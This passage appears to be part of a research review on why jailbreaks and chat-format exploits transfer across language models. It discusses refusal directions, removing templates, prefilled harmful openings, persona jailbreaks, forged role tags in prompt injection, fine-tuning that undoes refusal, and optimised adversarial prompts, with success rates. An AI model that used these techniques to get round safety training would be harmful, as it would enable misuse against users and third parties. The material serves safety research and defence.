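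Bosco and Srinivasan also fitted the rotation with one category of request left out, then tested the carried-over detector on that category. On the hardest category, it scored 0.75 and the target model's own detector scored 0.78. Across categories, the two scores rose and fell together. They take this as evidence of shared structure, but the scores would also match if the rotation had simply turned the source model's detector into the target's.

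A test with few labelled prompts is more persuasive. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 prompts to fit a map from Llama-3.1 to Falcon-Mamba, or to estimate a new direction from Falcon-Mamba alone. They tested both methods on a category of harm absent from both sets of prompts. When 5% of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged, the direction mapped from Llama-3.1 caught 74.2% of the harmful ones, compared with 62.8% for the new direction. The map apparently carried over information about kinds of harm absent from the prompts used to fit it, which suggests that the models share more than one broad distinction.

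A model can represent harmfulness without refusing. Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, but amplifying the direction that separated them never made it refuse. Models may therefore learn similar representations of harm from pretraining, while the link from those representations to refusal may depend on each developer's safety training.

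### A map fitted only on harmless text

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) avoided the main weakness of the rotation experiment by fitting its maps only on harmless texts. It used 27,000 of them, including Wikipedia passages and image captions. There were far more texts than dimensions in the vectors, so even a flexible linear map couldn't automatically match the two models perfectly.

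They computed a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of descriptions, each with an unsafe scene and a similar safe one. They then transferred it to the text encoders of image generators, the parts that convert a written prompt into vectors. The table shows how often the generators produced unsafe images from a standard set of 4,703 prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source of the direction.

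| Image generator | No change | Random direction | Generator's own direction | Carried by rotation | Carried by linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% |

The two Flux models give the clearest evidence, because a random direction did almost nothing to them. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction removed over 40% of the unsafe images, so simply disturbing the text encoder accounts for part of the effect. Rotation reduced unsafe images the most but often damaged the other images. On Z-Image-Turbo, it more than doubled a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. The linear map came close to the generator's own direction on both safety and image quality,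 as expected if it had carried over the same signal.

A source model from the target's own family had no clear advantage. Qwen-Image uses a Qwen text encoder, but under rotation a direction from Qwen3.5 reduced the share of unsafe images to 9.0%, about the same as a direction from Llama-3.1 did.

Compared with the rotation experiment, Poppi and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that models share structure beyond what the fitting prompts supplied. But it concerns the meaning of text and provides little evidence about refusal. A text encoder doesn't control whether a request is answered, and the direction makes a violent scene less violent without making the generator decline the request.

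### The assistant as a character

Models may also share a representation of the assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, while answering the same questions. For each character, it averaged each model's activations over the replies, then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

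In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant persona lay close to the professional end. The researchers measured how closely each character aligned with this direction in each model, and the results correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models.

The models shared less beyond this first direction. For the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and the others. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's direction was nearly unrelated to theirs. The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 had almost the same directions when processing the same replies, which is further evidence that the persona originates in pretraining.

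The first direction also affects safety. Jailbreaks that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, and pushing the activations towards its assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful replies. A similar direction leading away from the assistant in all unrelated models, if it exists, would help explain why persona jailbreaks transferred so often in Angell and colleagues' study.

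Some of the agreement may come from the method. The models played the same characters and answered the same questions, so they probably wrote similar text, and their activations would reflect that. The correlations compare how the models arrange characters, so they don't show that a direction from one model would work in another.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested a defence against persona jailbreaks that amplifies the refusal direction while suppressing a direction associated with the persona. It reduced the success rate of role-play jailbreaks from 81.5% to 17.5% on Falcon-Mamba, but failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2, in a different way on each.

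### Speakers and turns

None of this directly shows that unrelated models encode conversation structure similarly. *The Assistant Axis* compares characters that the assistant can play, not the assistant's words with the user's. Poppi and colleagues used descriptions and other plain text, which have no speakers to compare.

Angell and colleagues used chat templates, but their measure largely hides any effect of the template. Every prompt for a given model ended with the same assistant tag. Anything the tag adds equally to every activation vector doesn't affect the distances between them, or which prompts are neighbours. Two models could therefore represent the assistant tag completely differently and still have a high similarity score. The refusal direction has the same limitation, because subtracting one average from another removes whatever all the prompts have in common.

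Chang and colleagues' similarity scores compared how a single model represents two chat formats, not how two models represent the same one. The role probes are more relevant because they detect the perceived speaker in four models. However, each model had its own probe, so the results show that all four encode the speaker in a form a probe can read, not that they use the same form.

Researchers could test this by combining the methods. They would put the same neutral passages under user tags and tool tags in two models from different families and find the direction that separates the two roles in each. They would then fit a map between the models using harmless text in only one role, so that the map couldn't learn the difference between roles. It would be good evidence of a shared representation of speakers if the first model's role direction, mapped into the second model, made that model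 treat tool output more like a user's request, and a random direction had much less effect.

One of Bosco and Srinivasan's results shows that the format can greatly affect how refusal works inside a model. When they first amplified the refusal direction in RWKV-6, nothing happened, because they had left out the user and assistant labels that make up its native format. After they added the labels, amplifying the direction at one of the same points reduced attack success from 47.5% to 17.5%.

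## Does refusal depend on the chat format?

Refusal often depends on the chat format, but usually not on the exact template a model learned in training. Several models refuse nearly every harmful request in their native format but answer many of them without a chat format. These models still refuse when the requests are in another developer's format. Their refusal seems to depend on some sign that a conversation is under way and that the assistant's turn is next. Other models don't fit this pattern, so the format can explain only part of why exploits work on unrelated models.

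### Removing a format and replacing it

The best evidence still comes from the 2024 ChatBug tests, in which Jiang and colleagues sent the same harmful requests in each model's native format, with no format, in Vicuna's format and in OpenAI's ChatML. The table shows how many requests received a harmful answer, according to the moderator model.

| Model | Native format | No format | Vicuna's format | ChatML |
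|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | (native) | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% | no result |

Llama-3 and Llama-2 gave few harmful answers in either foreign format. Mistral gave fewer harmful answers in both foreign formats than in its own. It also gave more stock refusals in them, so the drop in harmful answers is not only due to rambling replies. These three models can refuse without the exact markers from their safety training.

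Vicuna and GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers about as often with a foreign chat format as with no format. Vicuna learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT conversations in a single layout, which may have tied its refusals to that layout. But two defences worked better on Vicuna in ChatML than without a format. A system message reminding the model to be responsible cut harmful answers to 2.7% in ChatML, but only to 16.3% without a format. Another defence, which favours safe tokens as the model writes, cut the ChatML figure to 3.3%, while the figure without a format rose to 55.0%. GPT-3.5's result is harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model.

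Removing the chat format also made other jailbreaks much stronger. On Llama-2, GPTFuzzer's prompts succeeded 7.3% of the time in the native format, and plain requests without the format succeeded 12.7% of the time. If the two methods worked independently, combining them would succeed about 19% of the time, but it succeeded 83.3% of the time. Perhaps either an obviously harmful request or a familiar format is enough for Llama-2 to refuse, and it fails mainly when both are missing.

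### What newer tests found

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison while studying how to repair models with damaged safety training. They sent 700 harmful requests to three undamaged models in the native format, a minimal format and a format invented for the experiment.

| Model | Native format | Minimal format | Invented format |
|---|---|---|---|
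| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 6.7% | 49.9% |

Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 repeat the ChatBug pattern, but Gemma-2 reverses it, refusing most requests in the minimal format and answering half of them in the invented one. Guo and colleagues describe the original models' refusals as largely independent of the template, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma-2's result.

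Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed one part of the format at a time. These are attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Full format | No sequence or turn markers | No role tags | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
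| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Llama became less safe as more of the chat format was removed, while Gemma changed little. Qwen was less safe when only the role tags were missing than when there was no format at all. So no single component of the format controls refusal in all three model families.

The same study also trained these models further on harmless instructions, using a larger model's outputs as a guide. Some copies were trained with the chat format and others with plain text. The table shows how many percentage points the extra training added to the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

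| Model | Chat training, chat test | Chat training, plain test | Plain training, chat test | Plain training, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4.1 | +19.2 | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +35.3 | +51.6 | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.7 | +9.2 | −1.4 | +12.7 |

Plain-text training weakened refusals of plain-text requests but barely affected refusals in the chat format. The two kinds of refusal must therefore be partly separate inside the model, but not fully, since training in the chat format weakened both. In one exception, on HarmBench, plain-text training made Llama 17.6 points less safe in the chat format and 2.1 points safer outside it.

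The format may be the easiest cue for a model to learn. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, followed a reasoning model through reinforcement learning for safety. The gap in safety between prompts with and without the chat template widened during the first 40 steps, then narrowed while the model refused more and more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues infer that the model first learned to associate the template with safe replies and later sensitive words with refusal.

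Guo, Budathoki and their colleagues used models released in 2023 and 2024. There appears to be no public test of the same kind on a model released in 2026. Users of hosted models usually can't remove the chat format, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the leading closed models.

### A single extra character

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, also from 2024, reports that adding one character at the end of the template, just before the reply, could make most of the models tested answer harmful requests. The study attributes this to tokenizers, which merge common sequences of characters into longer tokens. As a result, a model rarely sees a lone character as a separate token in pretraining, and the contexts in which it does see one influence what it writes next.

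In ChatBug, however, Llama-3 refused even under an entirely different template. A different template still ends with a label marking the assistant's turn, whereas an extra character separates that label from the reply. The text immediately before the reply may therefore matter more than the rest of the format.

### Template-anchored safety

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied these last tokens directly. A chat template puts the same few tokens between every user message and the reply, typically a marker that closes the user's turn and the assistant's role tag. Leong and colleagues call these tokens the template region. Because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, the template region can hold information about the request, but the markers before the request can't. They hypothesize that models rely too heavily on information gathered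 in this region when deciding whether to refuse, and they call this template-anchored safety alignment.

The experiments covered six models from three developers: two sizes of Gemma-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with the same number of tokens. When the request was harmful, the models' attention at the last position tended to shift from the request to the template region. In one part of Llama-3-8B, for example, it moved from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the role tag.

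Attention alone doesn't show that the region affects the decision, so Leong and colleagues also replaced activations. They processed a harmful request, then substituted activations from its harmless counterpart, either at the request's own tokens or in the template region. They left the last token alone because they used it to measure the result. A simple classifier read from that token's activations whether the model was going to comply, with an average accuracy of 98.7%. If $m$ is the classifier's compliance score, the effect of a substitution is the share of the gap it closes:

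$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{substituted}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the substitution changed nothing, and 1 means that the harmful request scored the same as the harmless one. Substituting activations in the template region had a large effect even when it covered only a few attention heads, the units that let a token use information from earlier tokens. Substituting them at the request's tokens had much less effect in most of the models, even across many heads.

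Leong and colleagues also kept the harmless activations in the template region while a model wrote its full answer. The model then complied about as often as it did under three established jailbreaks, or more often. The difference was largest on the two Llama-3 models, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks well. Real jailbreaks disturbed the template region too. In Llama-3-8B, the signal of harmfulness there stayed weak in successful jailbreaks, but in failed ones it started weak and rose sharply in the middle layers.

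These experiments show where a model gathers information about harm, but not that it needs those particular tokens to do so. A different template also puts tokens between the request and the reply, and the model may use those instead, which would explain why Llama-3 kept refusing in ChatML. The concentration also may not be specific to safety. These are the last tokens before the reply, so a model may use them to gather everything the answer depends on, including the request's topic and language.

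### The first few tokens of the reply

Safety training also changes the start of a reply more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also gave base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The share of harmful answers from Llama-2's base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, safety training can appear to succeed by changing only how a reply begins.

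To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models one token at a time, using a set of harmful answers. At position $k$, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability a model gives to token $v$ after seeing the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005.

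In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Supplying the start of the assistant's reply is so effective because the attacker writes the part that safety training changed most. In their tests, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer.

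"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" suggests two reasons why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. One is that people who write example conversations rarely write a harmful beginning followed by a refusal. The other is that in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets little training in how to stop one. Such shallow changes are also easy to undo. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

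Some of the difference between a chat model and its base model is unrelated to safety. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared activations in three such pairs. Giving only the chat model its template made the change from training appear to need 2.0 to 3.9 times as many dimensions to describe. Even when both models used the same template, the largest difference was mostly common to harmful and harmless requests. Nakamura had to subtract the part seen on harmless requests to recover something close to the refusal direction.

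#### What later work added

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), Kwon tested how far into the reply the weakness extends. Starting the reply with a cooperative opening reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100% to 3%. The activations for the request still signalled harm strongly, because the opening comes after the request and can't change them. Kwon then added the harm signal to the activations for the opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half of these tokens restored refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half at double strength gave only 6%, and adding it to the first token alone gave 9%. So the critical part of the reply is short, but longer than a single token.

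Kwon also blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the supplied opening. In a base model with no safety training, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. The opening therefore seems to work mainly because language models continue whatever text they are given, not because it switches off a safety mechanism. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also traces shallow alignment to this tendency, and argues that the tendency creates weaknesses beyond the opening of a reply.

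Two other studies from 2026 confirm how much the beginning matters:

- In *ALIGNBEAM*, a safety-trained model influenced which tokens Llama-3.1-8B chose. Guiding the first three steps raised refusals on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%. Guiding more than six steps added only about 4 points on a combined test set.
- *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that a refusal signal survives further training on harmless data, but a signal to comply overtakes it. Restoring the original last-layer activations at the reply's first position recovered 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing.

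However, a developer can move the point where safety training has the most effect so that it comes later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) repeated the divergence test on a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to answer. The divergence was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

### Restoring refusal partway through a reply

If models have learned to refuse at the beginning of a turn, starting a new turn should give them another chance to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tests this as a defence. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished conversation and adds the assistant's header, which contains its role tag, to the copy. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy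 and lets the reply continue.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence by supplying the first part of a harmful answer, from tens to thousands of tokens long. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on many models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its rate fell below 25% with 100 tokens. Inserting the header restored it to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. (Li and colleagues' later test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly everything, supplied only a sentence or two and so doesn't show how that model would handle a long harmful opening.)

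A second version of the defence applies a linear classifier to the header's activations and stops the reply if they indicate harm, so the model doesn't need to write a refusal. In Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, such classifiers were over 99.5% accurate on conversations held back from training. Classifiers that read the last token of the reply were consistently worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word for the assistant's role was among the most informative tokens, and header tokens were much more informative than an ordinary line break.

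The classifier also caught nearly all the harmful replies in test sets it hadn't seen in training, at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens. With a 500-token opening, Gemma-2-9B by itself refused at most 1.3% of requests on four test sets. A version trained to recover from harmful openings refused 47% to 61%.

The DeepSeek results show that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Inserting the header worked less well on DeepSeek, but the classifier still detected almost every harmful reply. The model had the necessary information but often didn't act on it, like the agents that recognised an injected command and did nothing about it.

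Zhang and colleagues describe the header as unlocking safety that the model already has. A more modest explanation is that the model treats the inserted header as the start of a new reply, which is where it learned to refuse. By then the context also contains part of a harmful answer, which is much clearer evidence of harm than a disguised request. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to distinguish using the header immediately after the prompt, but became easier to distinguish as the reply grew.

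### How a shared weak point could produce transfer

If refusal in many models depends on what happens at the boundary between the request and the reply, disturbing that boundary could weaken refusal in all of them, even if their chat markers have nothing in common. In any standard chat template, the tokens just before the reply come after the whole request and are nearly identical in every training conversation. The first tokens of the reply then determine whether the rest is a refusal. Ordinary safety training could therefore concentrate its effects at this boundary in different models, even if their developers have never shared data or copied one another.

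The internal evidence covers several model families. Leong and colleagues found the pattern in models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI, and Zhang and colleagues extended the finding about assistant headers to Qwen and gpt-oss. Their DeepSeek results add less evidence than results from a separate family would, because at least one of the DeepSeek models was a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

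In Li and colleagues' comparison of 32 open models, the attacker's text worked far better at the start of the reply than at the end of the user's message. This is the best behavioural evidence that refusal depends on the chat format. Kwon's base-model experiment suggests that putting text at the start of the reply works on so many models because every language model learns to continue text, whatever its developer does afterwards.

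An attacker still has to adapt this method to each model's template, but removing the format needs no adaptation because a bare request is the same for every model. In the ChatBug tests, bare requests produced harmful answers from all five models in the table. That meets the strict definition of transfer, but we can infer little from it about what the models share beyond some reliance on a format.

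Models that rely on the same position also aren't necessarily equally vulnerable. Without a chat format, Llama-2 gave far fewer harmful answers than Llama-3, and Gemma-2 was almost as safe as it was with one. Leong and colleagues found template-anchored safety in models including Gemma-2, so a model can evidently depend on the template region and still refuse when the template is removed. A better test would measure that dependence in many models and check whether it predicts how much each kind of format change weakens them.

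In prompt injection, the attacker wants to create a turn boundary rather than remove one. A forged role tag in a web page works if the model treats it as the start of a new turn. The header that Zhang and colleagues insert restores refusal in the same way. Training a model to ignore misplaced headers might therefore protect it from forged turns but make the inserted header less effective, unless the model can tell the software's markers from an attacker's imitation.

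## Why do some exploits fail to transfer?

An exploit can fail to transfer even between two models trained on the same data by the same method. Chance differences between training runs strongly affect which particular jailbreaks work, but have less effect on how strong a jailbreak is in general. Exploits can also fail because the attacker fitted them too closely to one model, or because the target resists almost all exploits.

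### Earlier failures

GCG, the automated prompt search in the ChatBug comparison, adds a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG described these strings as universal and transferable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested optimised strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently.

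An exploit's success depended heavily on how the developers had trained the target model. Models trained on people's preferences between responses were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimised on those same models. Models trained only to imitate example responses looked safe on ordinary harmful requests but were highly susceptible to the strings. When a string optimised on another model fails against a preference-trained model, the failure is weak evidence about transfer, because a string optimised on the target itself would probably have failed too.

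Image jailbreaks transferred even less. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images to jailbreak models that accept pictures as well as text. Across more than 40 models, the images worked on the models they were optimised on but hardly ever on others. They transferred partly, and only between very closely related models, such as two training checkpoints of the same model.

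These results suggest that optimised inputs depend on details that only closely related models share. They don't show whether those details come from the developer's choices or from chance.

### Training the same model again

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of chance directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with DataDecide, a public collection of base models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data recipes (training sets that differ in their sources, filtering or mixture). Each recipe has three base models that differ only in their seed, the number that determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training text.

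The researchers gave all 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 chat models. Each chat model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and together they gave about 9.6 million replies. A moderator model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The correlation between two models' rates shows whether the same prompts tend to work on both.

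Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, it might easily comply 8 times or 12 times out of 20. Even two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's replies into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From that they estimated the model's reliability, ρ, which is the correlation they would expect between two separate sets of 20 replies from the same model. They then divided the raw correlation by the highest value that sampling noise would allow:

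$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A \rho_B}}$$

In one group of twelve models, the reliabilities were about 0.945. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930, or 0.984 after correcting for reliability. Pairs from different runs on the same data had a raw correlation of 0.767, or 0.811 after correction.

The table gives the results for all 150 models. The third column shows how many of the prompts that broke one model at least 90% of the time also broke the other that often.

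| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Retraining the model lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

The small effect of data may partly reflect how similar the recipes are. Ten of the 25 draw on the same collection of web pages, DCLM. The recipe that stood out most keeps the 3% of those pages that a filter rates most educational. Its models had an average correlation of only 0.647 with models trained on other recipes. For this recipe, the data mattered nearly as much as the training run.

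Data also seemed to matter more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. The recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in the models' average vulnerability, and the pretraining run for 32%. This result is less certain because the run accounted for more than the recipe when a different moderator model was the judge.

### Where the differences come from

Chang, Kuo and colleagues also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed, so the initial weights and the order of the text were the same. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a short test, runs with the same seed had different weights after the first training step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

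After post-training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than for runs with different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights or only the order of the text made no measurable difference. A developer who retrained a model with the same settings would therefore get one with somewhat different weak spots.

Different runs still seem to refuse in a similar way. In twelve models trained on one recipe, the refusal directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular. But when the researchers rotated one run's direction into another's space, as Bosco and Srinivasan had done between architectures, removing the rotated direction substantially weakened refusal in 11 of the 12. For some of these models, the rotation depended heavily on the chat template's tokens. Without those tokens, the rotated direction's best match with the target's own directions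 fell from a cosine of at least 0.92 to at most 0.30.

Runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal. To test this, the researchers paired models from different runs and measured each model's activation along its own refusal direction at the last template token before the reply. For each prompt, they then set one model's value to match the other's, relative to each model's usual range, and kept the same adjustment while that model wrote its reply.

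This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for models from different runs and the correlation for models from the same run. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike than before. So about half of the difference depends on a single number per prompt, in the template region where Leong and colleagues found that several larger models gather information about harm. The other half remains unexplained, and the experiment covered only one data recipe.

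### General strength and particular pairings

Models share much of their vulnerability. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on other models. The prompts worked 99% as often on a model from the same training run as on the first model, and 92% as often on a model trained on different data.

The best attack was much less stable. Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 attack templates, which are reusable jailbreak texts with a place for the request (unrelated to chat templates). The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

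Many of the ranking changes involved sizeable gaps between templates, not just the tiny differences that can reorder the top of a ranking. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run.

To find out what the models had in common, the researchers divided each model's non-refusal rate for template *t* and request *q* into four parts:

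$$v_{t,q} = c + a_t + b_q + e_{t,q}$$

Here *c* is the model's average rate, $a_t$ is how much stronger or weaker the template is than average, and $b_q$ is how much easier or harder the request is than average. The remainder, $e_{t,q}$, is specific to that pairing of template and request. Suppose a model has an average rate of 50%, a template adds 20 points and a request subtracts 10. The expected rate is then 60%, so if the actual rate is 90%, the pairing accounts for the other 30 points.

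| Corrected correlation | Same run | Different runs, same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full non-refusal rates | 0.98 | 0.772 | 0.741 |
| Particular pairings only | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |

The gap between the first two columns is 0.210 with the full rates and 0.525 with only the pairings. The gap is smaller with the full rates because nearly all the models break more often under strong templates and refuse the plainest requests, which makes any two of them look alike. Without that common pattern, models from the same run still agree almost completely, but models from different runs agree much less.

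An attacker can expect a template that works well across many requests to do fairly well on other models, but can infer much less about other models from a template that works unusually well with one particular request.

Few prompts worked on every model. In one comparison of twelve models from three pretraining runs on the same data, 151 of the 3,212 prompts (4.7%) broke every model at least 90% of the time, and 215 broke no model more than 10% of the time. Only about 0.4% of the prompts reliably broke all 150 models, though any prompt is less likely to break them all as the number of models grows.

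The researchers could identify with 98% accuracy which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from, using its pattern of failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts.

### How far the result applies to commercial models

The gap between models from one run and models from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, the largest size tested. Three model sizes trained on one data recipe are too few to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

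The judge also counted too many successes. It estimated an average non-refusal rate of 53%, but checking against human labels lowered this to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed more agreement between models from the same run than between models from different runs, although the size of the difference was uncertain.

A more important limit is that all 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues replaced those examples with other public ones for a few base models. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety examples had a correlation of only 0.558, which fell to 0.470 when the pretraining run also differed. Changing the safety examples therefore mattered more than training the base model again.

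Most of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, on which models from the same run had a correlation of 0.390. On the 1,212 prompts with attack templates, the correlation was 0.821. The original safety examples included training data from WildJailbreak, so the models probably learned to handle those prompts in a particular way. Companies choose their own safety examples, which suggests that the 0.779 for models with different data is too high for models from different companies.

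The prompts were also mostly ordinary written jailbreaks, placed in the user's message with the chat format intact. Nobody seems to have tested whether the success of format exploits varies as much between training runs. If it does, the ChatInject results would be harder to interpret, because they cover one release from each model family. When a foreign format works on one model but not on another, the cause might be chance variation in one training run, even if the templates and training data look like a better explanation.

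### Inputs fitted to one model

An attacker who optimises an input on one model may also exploit quirks that other models lack. Wu, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) provide some evidence of this in *JailBound*. They started with readable jailbreak prompts and adjusted parts of them to make Qwen2.5-14B more likely to comply. One version of their search favoured inputs that were effective and stayed effective after small changes, while the other favoured inputs for which a small change had a large effect. They then sent the resulting text unchanged to other models.

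| Model | Starting prompts | Search for strength | Search for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (source) | 16.4% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-3 (listed as 9B) | 15.7% | 36.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 35.7% | 53.1% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 48.1% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 28.9% | 43.5% |
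| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 16.1% | 25.5% |

The search for strength added 55 points to the success rate on the source model but only 12 to 21 points on the other open models. The search for sensitivity added 32 points on the source model and 27 to 36 on the others, so nearly all of its benefit transferred. It also transferred better to every other model Wu and colleagues tested.

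This looks like overfitting, in which a search exploits features that matter only on the model where it was run. However, the researchers didn't test the cause, and overfitting to Qwen can't explain one result. On all six of the other open models in the table, inputs from the search for sensitivity on Qwen worked better than inputs from the same search run on the target itself. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 53.1% and 34.9%. Perhaps the search works better on a larger model.

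In another of the study's comparisons on the same source model, the search for strength led by 64.5% to 58.0%, a much smaller margin than in the table. Each rate comes from about 169 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that work strongly on a source model are more likely to transfer. They used existing jailbreak methods, many of which probably work for reasons that aren't specific to one model. An exploit found by searching on a single model can also rely on that model's quirks, so the same success rate on the source may be weaker evidence that it will transfer.

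#### Differences between target families

The targets' families explain little of the variation in the table. Averaged over the two searches, Yi-6B broke 56.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family as the source, broke 41.9% of the time. But Yi-6B was already much more vulnerable to the starting prompts, and optimisation raised the break rate by about 23 points on both models. The average gain was largest on Gemma-3, at 28 points, and smallest on Llama-3.1-8B, at 20 points, with the two Qwen targets in between.

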